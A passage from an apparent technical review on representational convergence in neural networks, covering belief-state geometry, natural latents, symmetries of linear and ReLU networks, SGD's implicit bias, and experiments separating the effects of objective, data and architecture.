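Sometimes even the objective and the data together allow several geometries. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes at once and merged their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. An ideal predictor could, without losing information, track either one joint belief, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take ten in total. The trained transformers needed about 11 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in their activations, close to the number for separate beliefs. Larger networks with ample room for the joint belief behaved the same way.

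The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made the five beliefs depend on each other, so tracking them separately hurt prediction. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and expanded to more dimensions later if the noise was heavy enough. A preference for lower loss cannot explain the early compression. It is an example of implicit bias, a training method's tendency towards some solutions over others.

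Architecture also affects the representation. A transformer combines earlier tokens through attention, which processes them in parallel and so cannot follow the belief formula step by step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, had to modify the equations for this constraint to predict the geometry in detail. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that analysing an ideal predictor is not enough to predict how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training.

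The evidence from large language models is thinner. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, existing models read long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. After at least 15,000 tokens, linear maps recovered the belief states, and their advantage over the controls was about as large as the theory predicted for each process. The result was weaker in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), where a hidden variable with eight states influenced otherwise ordinary-looking text. The best layer of a model trained on that text gave an R² of 0.49. Its most probable state was correct 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing the hidden process and found 13 candidate structures. Only a few passed tests for predictive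 information.

The belief states for natural language would need more dimensions than any network's activations have, according to the 2024 paper, so a language model would have to compress them. The theory does not yet predict which distinctions between belief states the compression would preserve.

### Variables that every accurate model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two accurate models must share a concept, whatever their internal design. They imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they observe but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

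Take two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. Their temperature has two properties:

- Mediation: once one knows the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either portion alone is enough to determine the temperature.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. This holds because whatever both portions reveal is shared information, all of which has to pass through the mediator. So if Bob's latent accounts for the connection between the two portions, it must determine the temperature, even if Bob has no name for it.

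They also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Suppose two weather stations have loosely correlated readings, and Alice explains the correlation by the regional weather. Bob could use the first station's reading as his latent, because once that reading is known, the first station provides no further information about the second. But the reading does not determine the regional weather, so Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's, and the two have different concepts even though they make identical predictions.

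The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, which matters because few real variables satisfy either condition exactly. But they assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of the observations, and that each reasoner's latents fully account for the connection between those observations. Nobody has shown that a trained network's activations do this. Even if they do, the theorems would show that the latents share information, not that they have similar geometry. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's could be arbitrarily complicated, so a linear readout might not find it.

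Whether a natural latent exists depends on the probability distribution of the observations, not on a network's objective, and many distributions have none. If two networks both represent the temperature of a gas because it is a natural latent, they do so because both predict the gas accurately and every portion of it reveals the same temperature. Any objective that led to equally accurate predictions would have the same result.

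## When many solutions reach the same loss, what makes training choose similar ones?

Separately trained networks often develop similar internal structures even when the objective and the data allow several different ones, so something besides the training loss must narrow the choice. Some researchers argue that the training method steers networks towards a small part of a large set of solutions. Others argue that hard tasks allow only a small set of solutions. The two explanations are easiest to compare in a linear network, where every solution has an exact mathematical description.

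### One function, many representations

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by two matrices:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, the hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation to Qh but leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels.

Suppose both matrices are the 2 × 2 identity, so the network copies its input, and let Q = diag(10, 0.1). This Q multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1. Take three inputs, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1):

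| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
| W₂ | diag(1, 1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Outputs for a, b, c | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Representations of a, b, c | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (10, 0), (0, 0.1), (10, 0.1) |
| Similarity matrix of a and b | diag(1, 1) | diag(100, 0.01) |
| Distance from c to a | 1 | 0.1 |
| Distance from c to b | 1 | 10 |
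| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | 200.02 |

Input c starts out equally far from a and b, and ends up a hundred times farther from b than from a. Both networks have the same loss on any data, so an objective that scores only outputs cannot distinguish them. Since Q can be any invertible matrix, the networks with this same loss form a continuous surface, called the solution manifold.

The two networks do differ in the last row of the table. The stretched network needs much larger weights, so a training method that favors small weights would avoid it.

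### Four classes of optimal solution

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived equations for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network trained on squared error. They assume only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They distinguish four classes, some of which lie inside others:

| Class | What the network minimises besides the training loss | Is the similarity matrix unique? |
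|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | no |
| Least-squares solutions | the size of the overall map, W₂W₁ | no |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | the size of the hidden activations plus that of W₂ | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | the size of W₁ plus that of W₂ | yes |

"Size" here means the sum of squared entries. The identity network in the example belongs to the last class, because the squared weights of any two matrices whose product is the identity sum to at least 4.

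In the first two classes the representation is almost arbitrary. On a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy, one optimal network had hidden vectors that formed the outline of an elephant when plotted as points. Its similarity matrix had a clear structure that was unrelated to the hierarchy. In the other two classes, the training data determine the similarity matrix completely, and the hidden vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The minimum representation-norm solution reflected the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm solution mixed the hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

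The least-squares class shows that a preference for simple functions is not enough to make representations similar. These networks compute the smallest map that fits the data, yet their representations can vary almost as much as those of any other optimal network. The preference has to apply to how the network computes the function. The choice of preference also matters, because the two that each produce a unique similarity matrix generally produce different ones. The matrices coincide when the inputs are whitened, meaning that their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

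### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues then asked what practical advantage could push networks towards the constrained classes. They considered three candidates.

Better generalisation does not explain why training chooses similar solutions. A network's error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and the two networks in the worked example make the same prediction for every input, so they generalise equally well.

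Robustness to noise in the inputs fails for a similar reason. If random noise of variance σ² disturbs each input, the expected loss rises by

(σ² / 2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²

This again involves only the product. It favours least-squares solutions, whose representations can still take almost any shape.

Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the representation. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss rises in proportion to

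‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant

where X contains the training inputs. Each matrix now counts separately, because an error in one layer passes through the other. Suppose the weight into the second hidden unit is off by 0.01. In the identity network, the output for input b changes by 0.01. In the stretched network, the next layer multiplies that error by 10, so the output changes by 0.1. With a and b as the training inputs, the part of the formula that varies is 4 for the identity network and 200.02 for the stretched one. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this cost.

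The same pattern appeared in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained eight networks with 1,024 hidden units each, starting from small weights, and then rewrote them without changing their outputs. Noise in the weights damaged networks with rescaled, idle or duplicated units faster than the originals. Duplicated units did less harm than rescaled or idle ones because the noise partly averaged out across the copies. Rewriting only the weights for input directions that never occur in the data made no difference.

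The analysis covers the set of solutions but not how any algorithm moves through it, so it does not show that training favours solutions that are robust to weight noise. Braun and colleagues suggest that explicit or implicit pressure towards small weights could have the same effect, and describe this as an inductive bias rather than a general principle. If they are right, networks trained on the same data become alike because of the training recipe as well as the objective.

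### Wider networks have more room to differ

Modern networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The ReLU rules out most choices of Q, because a rotation after a ReLU cannot undo a rotation before it. This suggests that nonlinear networks may have less freedom.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a network's representation can still vary considerably when its output is fixed. They studied a broad class of changes to a network with one hidden layer that leave its output exactly the same. In the representation, all of these changes amount to adding, duplicating or scaling units. An added unit whose outgoing weight is zero can have any incoming weights without affecting the output,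 but its activations are still among those that researchers compare.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting weights produced six solutions, which fell into two families. The families solved the task with different functions, and their similarity matrices were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family and added scaled-up copies of a unit from the other, with outgoing weights of zero so that the network's output did not change. The copies' contribution to the similarity matrix was almost perfectly correlated with the other family's matrix, and it pulled the enlarged network's whole matrix towards that one.

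Their theorems show that this holds generally for ReLU networks. For a given function and reference similarity matrix, such as one from a brain recording, the range of possible correlations with the reference grows as the hidden layer widens, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the range typically runs from almost −1 to almost 1.

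The width at which the theorem guarantees the full range can be impractical. For P test inputs, it is P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units more than the smallest width that can compute the function. With 1,024 inputs, that is more than half a million extra units. Imitating one particular ReLU network takes far fewer extra units, only as many as that network has.

A preference for small weights also narrows the possible representations here. The smallest-weight version of a network has no idle units, and each remaining feature counts in the similarity matrix according to how much it contributes to the output. If the features meet an independence condition, as they do in all six XOR solutions, the theorem assigns each function a unique similarity matrix that does not change with width. But two networks that solve XOR with different functions can still have different representations after both have reached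 their smallest weights.

### How training noise can select aligned solutions

Training itself could favour some solutions over others with the same loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples and takes a step of finite size. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue that the randomness and the finite steps favour one particular representation. They explain in detail a proof that first appeared in Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), *Neural Thermodynamics*.

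Their model is a deep linear network placed between two fixed, invertible matrices, which stand in for the rest of a larger network. The correct output is a linear function of the input plus random label noise:

y = Vx + ε

Two such networks, A and B, may have different depths, widths and surrounding matrices. Their inputs may also differ, with A receiving Z_A x and B receiving Z_B x, for any invertible matrices Z_A and Z_B. This is a simplified version of training one network on images and another on captions. Two layers are perfectly aligned if, for every pair of data points, the inner product of their representations is the same in both layers, up to one overall factor.

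Almost all optimal solutions in this model are unaligned, because one can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two layers, as in the worked example. The argument that SGD nevertheless prefers aligned solutions runs as follows:

1. One step of size η on the loss ℓ leads to nearly the same place as many tiny steps on a modified loss, ℓ + (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖², where ∇ℓ is the gradient. Averaged over batches, the extra term penalises large gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call it an entropy, and the total an entropic loss, by analogy with thermodynamics.
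2. All optimal solutions have the same ordinary loss, so the extra term decides between them. It does not vanish at the optimum, because noisy labels keep pulling the weights in different directions.
3. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse leaves the output alone but changes the gradients. Stretching a hidden layer increases the gradients for the weights after it and reduces those for the weights before it. For each kind of stretch, one amount makes the total smallest.
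4. At that point the gradients of neighbouring layers balance: E[GᵢGᵢᵀ] = E[Gᵢ₊₁ᵀGᵢ₊₁], where Gᵢ is the gradient for layer i's weights and E is the average over the data.
5. At the optimum, the only remaining error is label noise, which is independent of the input. The balance then means that the activations in a hidden layer vary in the same pattern as the error signals that reach it from the output.
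6. The weights before the layer determine its activations, the weights after it determine the error signals, and the product of all the weights is fixed. Together these conditions determine the representation up to rotation and scale. The surrounding matrices and the view of the data cancel out.

Every hidden layer of both networks satisfies the same equations. The theorem therefore implies that every layer of A is perfectly aligned with every layer of B and with every other layer of A.

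In the two-unit example, suppose a and b occur equally often and both outputs have equally strong label noise. The average squared gradient is then about 50 times as large for the stretched network as for the identity network, the same ratio as for the squared weights. In this case, SGD and a preference for small weights both favor the identity network.

They disagree once the networks have different views of the data. Suppose both networks still have to output x, but B's first input arrives four times as strong, so Z_B = diag(4, 1). The hidden vectors for a and b become:

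| What training minimises | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Average squared gradient | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.71, 0) and (0, 1.71) |

With the smallest weights, B represents its stronger input with a longer vector, because a strong input needs only small weights to produce one. With the smallest gradients, B's representation is a scaled copy of A's. Braun and colleagues proved that the smallest weights give a unique geometry for a given dataset, but that geometry can therefore differ between datasets that are different views of the same events.

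### What breaks the alignment

Ziyin and Chuang list six departures from the ideal model that prevent perfect alignment:

| Departure | Why alignment fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, a penalty on large weights | It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, so hidden layers depend on the view of the data. |
| Infinitely small training steps | The entropy term disappears, and the result depends on the starting weights. |
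| Transformed labels | The transformation enters the equations for the hidden layers. |
| Stopping at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not lowest | The network has learned only part of the correct map. |
| Features present in only one network's data | The networks represent different information if the labels depend on those features. |
| The "edge of stability", where the loss surface is as sharply curved as the step size allows | The aligned solution can be too sharply curved for training to settle there. |

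According to a note in the paper, alignment also fails if the remaining error depends on the input. This is a serious restriction for language models, since the next word is almost certain in some texts and very uncertain in others. Weight decay is also common in practice. The result on labels matters most for the wider question, because even in this idealised setting, two networks trained towards differently transformed targets do not end up aligned. The theorem therefore does not explain convergence between networks with different objectives.

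The proof also describes the lowest point of the entropic loss but does not establish that SGD reaches it. The experiments provide partial evidence that it does. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits, with each network's images scrambled by a different random transformation. Every pair of layers became aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity. A separate test supports the mechanism. When the researchers lowered an image classifier's learning rate during training, its gradients grew, as they should if larger steps penalise large gradients.

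They also found positive alignment between the layers of two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, but this is weaker evidence because the networks shared their training data and much of their design. The researchers acknowledge that the theory covers only networks with exact symmetries, although networks without them behaved broadly the same way.

None of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed explains the alignment in this model. The model has one task, extra capacity plays no part, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so none is a simpler fit than another.

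Recurrent networks provide further evidence that training favours some solutions over others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that penalising similarity to earlier networks uncovers solutions with different geometry and dynamics that ordinary training misses. Ordinary training does not always lead to the same solution, however. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks with the same task and loss developed several internal structures, although a largely separate group of units for the slow theta rhythm appeared in most runs.

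### Do hard tasks leave fewer solutions?

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021), an early version of their 2024 paper, sets out a different explanation, the contravariance principle. If hard tasks have few solutions, two networks that solve the same hard task are likely to resemble each other, however training found their solutions.

Huh and colleagues adopt this idea as the first of their three proposed causes of convergence:

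- **Task generality.** Every training example and every task is a constraint on the network, and fewer representations satisfy many constraints than satisfy a few. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once, because different passages call for different skills.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and will miss it in different ways. Larger networks are more likely to find it.
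- **Simplicity bias.** Large networks could fit the same data in many complicated ways. Deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency strengthens with size.

The task-generality argument is right that adding a task can remove solutions but cannot create any, but the remaining solutions are not necessarily more alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that "a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones." Suppose an easy task has a hundred solutions, of which 98 are almost the same and the other two differ greatly from each other. If a harder task eliminates the 98, two training runs are more likely to reach different solutions than before.

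Harder tasks constrain what information a representation contains. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also carry the same information about any coarser task derived from it. Two networks that match on dog breeds must also match on whether a picture shows a dog. The converse does not hold, because networks that match only on a coarse task may keep different details that the task does not need. Even for the most detailed task, reconstructing the whole input, the theorem is about information and not geometry, so it does not distinguish the identity network from the stretched one.

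The capacity argument relies on there being one best representation. In the linear example there are infinitely many, and a larger network can express all of them. Theiss and colleagues also find that in nonlinear networks, extra width enlarges the set of geometries that a given function allows, so capacity by itself makes agreement less likely. They add that in practice models grow along with their tasks, so the set of solutions need not shrink as tasks become harder.

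Simplicity bias can overcome this objection only if "simple" describes how the network implements its function. A bias towards small weights or small gradients can determine the representation, but a bias towards simple functions does not, as the least-squares solutions show. Of the causes Huh and colleagues propose, the theorems most directly support the third, simplicity bias, when it takes this form.

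### When linear agreement forces units to match

Yamins and Nayebi turn contravariance into theorems. Their results connect weak alignment (a linear map between representations) with strong alignment (matching units).

The argument depends on the bend in the ReLU, where a unit's input crosses zero and its output changes slope. Suppose one network has units that bend at z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while another has a unit that bends at z₁ + z₂ = 0. No weighted sum of the first network's outputs can bend along that line. So if two networks are linearly related both before and after the ReLU, their units must bend in the same places and therefore match.

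This works only for units that the network uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. For a given loss, let m be the smallest number of used units that any network of the chosen design needs in a layer. If two networks reach that loss and are exactly weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

share of units that match ≥ m / d

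where d is the layer's width. If the task requires at least 1,000 used units in a layer of 4,000, at least a quarter of them match. The number m serves as a measure of how hard the task is.

The first theorem assumes that the networks already agree linearly at neighbouring layers. A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, aims to explain that agreement. It starts from two networks that are linearly related only at the final layer and works backwards:

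1. Write the shared final-layer values as a weighted sum of nonlinear units in each network.
2. If the layer is minimal, meaning that its distinct units do not duplicate each other's work, there is almost always only one such sum. The units in the two networks must then match.
3. Matching units give the previous layer a shared target, so the argument repeats one layer earlier.

Some experimental evidence is consistent with this account. Thobani and co-authors compared image classifiers trained from different seeds and found that linear agreement between them was high before each nonlinearity, dropped after it and recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi interpret the drops as evidence that the networks use their nonlinear units, since unused units could not reduce the agreement.

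Distances can differ even when units match, because under the theorem a ReLU unit still counts as matched after it has been stretched. A ReLU version of the stretched network would be strongly aligned with the original, but its neighbours and CKA score would differ. Yamins and Nayebi recognise this for RSA and CKA, and show how to separate a core geometry, which the task determines, from changes such as scaling and duplication. In transformers, matching applies to the units inside each block but not to the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

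### Are large networks minimal?

The theorems would explain much of the observed similarity if trained networks met their assumptions. The obvious difficulty is overparametrised networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. These networks can have idle units, and a network with idle units, like the enlarged XOR network, does not meet the assumptions.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with a layer's width, not with the total number of parameters. A network can have many redundant parameters and still use most of the units in each layer. They note that a standard vision transformer has 768-dimensional embeddings and 3,072 units in the wider layers inside its blocks, which is modest for the range of things it must recognise. They also note that language models keep reaching lower loss as they get larger, and infer that the extra capacity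 is useful.

That reply makes widespread use plausible but does not show that m is large. A network may use every unit it has even though a smaller one could reach the same loss, and m counts only what the smallest solution needs. If the loss falls as units are added, some of the extra units help, but the task may still not require most of them. Yamins and Nayebi accept that measuring m will take experiments such as removing units, narrowing single layers or retraining at restricted widths.

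Approximate agreement raises a further problem. If the final layers differ by an error e, the zippering theorem guarantees that, r layers back, at least this share of units match with accuracy θ:

1 − e² · (L₁L₂ … Lᵣ)² / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Each L is the largest factor by which an error can grow when traced back through one layer. Suppose every L is 2, the networks have ten layers to trace back through, d is 1,000 and θ is 0.9. The guarantee then exceeds zero only if e is below about 0.003. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so it is unclear whether the guarantee exceeds zero in practice.

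Yamins and Nayebi also rely on exceptions being rare. Zippering can fail, but only for a vanishing share of possible weight combinations. Training does not pick weights at random, though, so it could still favour rare solutions. It does in Ziyin and Chuang's model, where perfectly aligned solutions are a vanishing share of the optimal ones. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions to their theorem, but they list the question as open.

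Experiments on task difficulty partly support the principle. Yamins and Nayebi report that in a 2025 study by Huang and co-authors, recurrent networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics across seeds but more different weights. Harder tasks seem to constrain a network's dynamics while leaving more sets of weights that can produce them.

The contravariance theorems also apply to networks that solve the same task. Yamins and Nayebi contrast this with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns networks with different tasks drawn from the same world. They expect much lower agreement in that case and consider the evidence for the hypothesis mostly empirical so far. There is not yet a proof, based on either a shared task or the noise in SGD, that the representations of a vision model and a language model should agree.

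## Is it the objective, the data or the architecture that makes networks alike?

Huh and colleagues claim in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" that networks converge even when their objectives differ. If they are right, a shared objective cannot explain the convergence, which makes the hypothesis hard to use in support of the view that objectives fix internal structure. They propose that the cause is the one world that photographs and sentences both record. The shared cause would then be the data, or whatever produced the data.

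Neuroscientists also ask whether stimuli or internal constraints have more influence on representations. According to *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025), different people should form similar representations that match the structure of their surroundings if stimuli dominate, but their representations may diverge if internal constraints do. There is evidence for both. Differences in how people perceive motion and colour are linked to their brain anatomy, but people show similar brain activity when they process the same natural scenes.

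### Could different objectives amount to one?

A defender of the objective can reply that the objectives differed only in their formulas, since the same network can minimise two different formulas. In contrastive learning, for example, the InfoNCE loss requires a network to pick an item's true partner out of a batch, while the sigmoid loss requires it to judge each pair separately. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that a network with no limits on its form minimises either loss when the inner products of its embeddings equal the pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

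Predicting the next word, filling in a hidden patch and matching two crops of a photograph all reward a network for learning which things occur together. If these are all forms of one prediction task, the networks that converged after training on them did share an objective.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that real networks converge on a table of mutual information, for four reasons:

- The table may differ between datasets and modalities.
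- It covers billions of items, but the vectors in practice have at most about 4,096 dimensions, so their inner products could match it only if it had an unusually simple structure. The researchers know of no evidence that it does.
- Models such as CLIP also learn a temperature, a number that rescales all the inner products, and this changes which networks minimise the loss.
- It is unclear what the table has to do with language models or with image models trained in other ways.

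These objections apply to one proposed minimiser, and the objectives could still share another. The broader reply treats them all as one objective, "predict one part of the data from another". But that describes most modern training, and the same prediction objective produced representations shaped like a triangle or a fractal depending on the process that generated the data. If all these objectives count as one, the data have to explain nearly everything specific about the representation.

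Researchers could test the reply by training several networks from different seeds on each of several objectives, with the same data and architecture throughout. If the objectives share a minimiser that fixes the representation, two well-trained networks with different objectives should be as alike as two trained on the same objective from different seeds. If each objective shapes the representation in its own way, networks with different objectives should remain less alike than networks with the same one, however well they are trained.

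In Huh and colleagues' survey, MAE, whose training objective is to fill in hidden image patches, aligned surprisingly poorly with other vision models. Bangachev and colleagues found the same, but the difference largely disappeared when they used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. MAE may therefore contain much of the same information as the other models in a different geometry. Both studies compared existing models trained on different data, so the objective may not be the only reason for MAE's poor alignment.

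### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 existing vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. Thirty had learned to classify labelled images, 20 were self-supervised and 14 had learned to match images with text. The researchers calculated CKA for every pair of models on each of 23 datasets, which ranged from photographs of pets to medical scans. For each pair of datasets, they then correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.756.

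This correlation measures consistency, not similarity. Suppose three pairs of models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on flowers, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on medical scans. The two lists correlate perfectly, even though every pair is half as similar on the scans. If all pairs score about 0.9 on both datasets but their ranking differs between the two, similarity is high and consistency is low.

The objective was the attribute most clearly related to consistency. Pairs of self-supervised models were the most consistent, and pairs of an image–text model and a classifier were the least. Model size mattered less, and architecture hardly at all. The ranking by similarity was different, with image–text models the most alike. The paper therefore shows that objectives affect whether similarities measured on one dataset carry over to another, but it does not show that sharing an objective makes two networks alike.

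When the researchers mapped the models on three datasets, all the image–text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, but the models did not obviously cluster by architecture or size. However, no image–text model had trained on either version of ImageNet, and only image–text models had trained on the largest datasets. Twelve of the 14 image–text models also used the vision transformer architecture. Their high similarity could therefore come from their objective, their captioned web images or their architecture.

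Ciernik and colleagues tried to separate the effects of objective, data and architecture with six reference models, one convolutional and one transformer for each kind of objective. The consistency results held for both architectures, so architecture is an unlikely explanation, but the six models still differed in their training data.

In their survey, whether accurate models had similar representations also depended partly on the images used to compare them. On single-domain datasets such as flowers or pets, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar ones. The researchers suggest that varied scenes offer many usable cues, including backgrounds, so models can succeed in more ways.

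### The same images with different labels

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained their own networks, which let them change one factor at a time. They built a set of images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. Two networks with the same architecture received exactly the same images, but the researchers varied how much their labels had in common:

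| Overlap | Labels for the first network | Labels for the second | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | shape | digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one of three versions) | shape and digit | shape and colour | 80 and 80 |
| Full | shape, digit and colour | shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with the overlap in labels, so the networks' similarity depended on what they had to predict from the images as well as on the images they shared.

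The number of classes also rose. A network that has to distinguish 800 combinations must keep the colour and digit information that a network sorting only shapes can discard. Harder tasks may therefore account for part of the rise. A pair of networks that both learned only shapes would have helped to separate the two effects.

The experiment also shows that objective and data can be hard to separate. The researchers say they changed the task, but both networks minimised the same cross-entropy formula, and labels are part of the training data. No one could have predicted from the formula alone which pairs would be most alike.

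In a second experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied the share of training examples that two networks had in common, from none to all. CKA generally rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, with some exceptions among image generators. It also rose when measured on kinds of images and text that the networks had not trained on. But even the pairs with no examples in common trained on data from the same collection, so the experiment isolates the effect of shared examples and does not test the effect of a shared source.

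Varying the classes each network learned changed how much both their tasks and their training examples overlapped. Similarity usually rose with this overlap, but for two of the image datasets it fell on test images like those used in training.

The mutual information between overlap and CKA, calculated to compare the factors, was 0.360 for examples, 0.566 for labels and 0.747 for both together. These figures measure how well the amount of overlap predicts the CKA score. They do not rank the causes by strength, because a small but regular effect can score higher than a large, noisy one. The figure for labels comes from one architecture and one artificial dataset, while the other two average over several kinds of model.

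### Nine tasks, 19 architectures and 20 seeds

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, came closer to the deciding experiment. They assembled three sets of vision networks:

- 20 networks with the same design, task and data but different seeds
- 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet images
- nine networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different tasks, including classification, contrastive learning, detecting how an image has been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles

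They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then tested how well a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each component. A component's universality score is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values across the other networks. A score near 1 means that most of the other networks contain the same information in linear form.

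In all three sets, most components scored near 0 and a small group scored near 1. In the set with different tasks, the 100 most universal components near the end of the networks grouped images by meaning, with clusters for people, animals, food and sport. Distances between images in these components correlated at 0.37 with distances between the images' descriptions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal components.

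This result is evidence against any particular architecture as the source of the agreement, and also against the objective, since the universal components appeared under nine different tasks. The objective does not determine the remaining components either, because most components were idiosyncratic even among networks that differed only in their random seeds.

However, the count of idiosyncratic components exaggerates the disagreement between networks. It weights every component equally, including those along which the activations barely vary, while the universal components tend to carry much of the variance. The study also has only one network for each of the nine tasks. If jigsaw training always produced a component that no other task did, that component would look just as idiosyncratic as one caused by the random seed. The study can therefore show that some structure survives a change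 of task, but not how much structure each task adds.

Untrained networks also shared components, because natural photographs have regularities that survive random filters. In layers near the output, these components reflected coarse patterns of light and dark and had almost no relation to meaning. The meaningful shared components emerged only with training, but did not require any particular task.

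### Supervised and self-supervised networks, layer by layer

Chen and Bonner found that depth had no strong effect on whether components were universal. Both universal and idiosyncratic components appeared at every depth they sampled, including the deepest. Earlier stitching experiments had suggested that early layers are more interchangeable than late ones, which might lead one to expect an objective to affect mainly the layers near the output. However, Chen and Bonner's score allows any weighted sum of units from any layer of the other network, so two networks could share a component but compute it at different depths.

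*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) reports that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data had drastically different arrangements of their intermediate layers, even when they predicted brain scans about equally well. CLIP's layers followed the order of the visual system, from early areas to later ones, while networks trained with labels to classify or segment images departed from that order. Objective and data changed together, so either could be responsible for the difference.

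Changing the objective can also change the data in a less obvious way. Contrastive training shows a network cropped, recoloured and grey versions of each picture, whereas ordinary classification uses fewer alterations. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* controls for this by training AlexNet on ImageNet in three ways: with a contrastive loss, with labels, and with labels plus the contrastive alterations. The contrastive network best matched recordings from mouse visual areas, and adding the alterations to label training did not improve the match. This suggests that the loss itself made the difference, at least for this architecture and comparison.

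Self-supervised objectives also differ from one another. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* shows that a network can learn some category structure without labels, because things that look alike often belong to the same category. But it cites evidence that some self-supervised objectives produce networks that match the brain less well than networks trained with labels. "Supervised" and "self-supervised" are therefore too broad to treat as two settings of a single factor.

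### Keeping the objective and changing the images

Ciernik and colleagues tested the effect of training data using four convolutional architectures, each with one version trained on ImageNet's objects and another on Places365's scenes, with the same kind of supervised objective. Pairs trained on scenes were more consistent across datasets than pairs trained on objects. The researchers suggest that a narrower domain leaves fewer solutions. If so, varied data might make networks less consistent, which fits poorly with the idea that broader training drives convergence. But the test covers only eight networks and again measures consistency.

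They also cite a 2024 study by Conwell and co-authors as evidence that training data may affect similarity more than architecture, objective or choice of measure do. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work by the same group for the narrower claim that training data strongly affect how well networks match the brain.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested how training data affects a network's similarity to the brain. They trained three new networks with the same self-supervised method, DINOv3, and the same 300-million-parameter architecture. One was trained on 10 million everyday pictures, another on 10 million satellite images and the third on 10 million microscope images of cells. They then fitted linear maps from the networks' activations to brain recordings of people looking at natural images.

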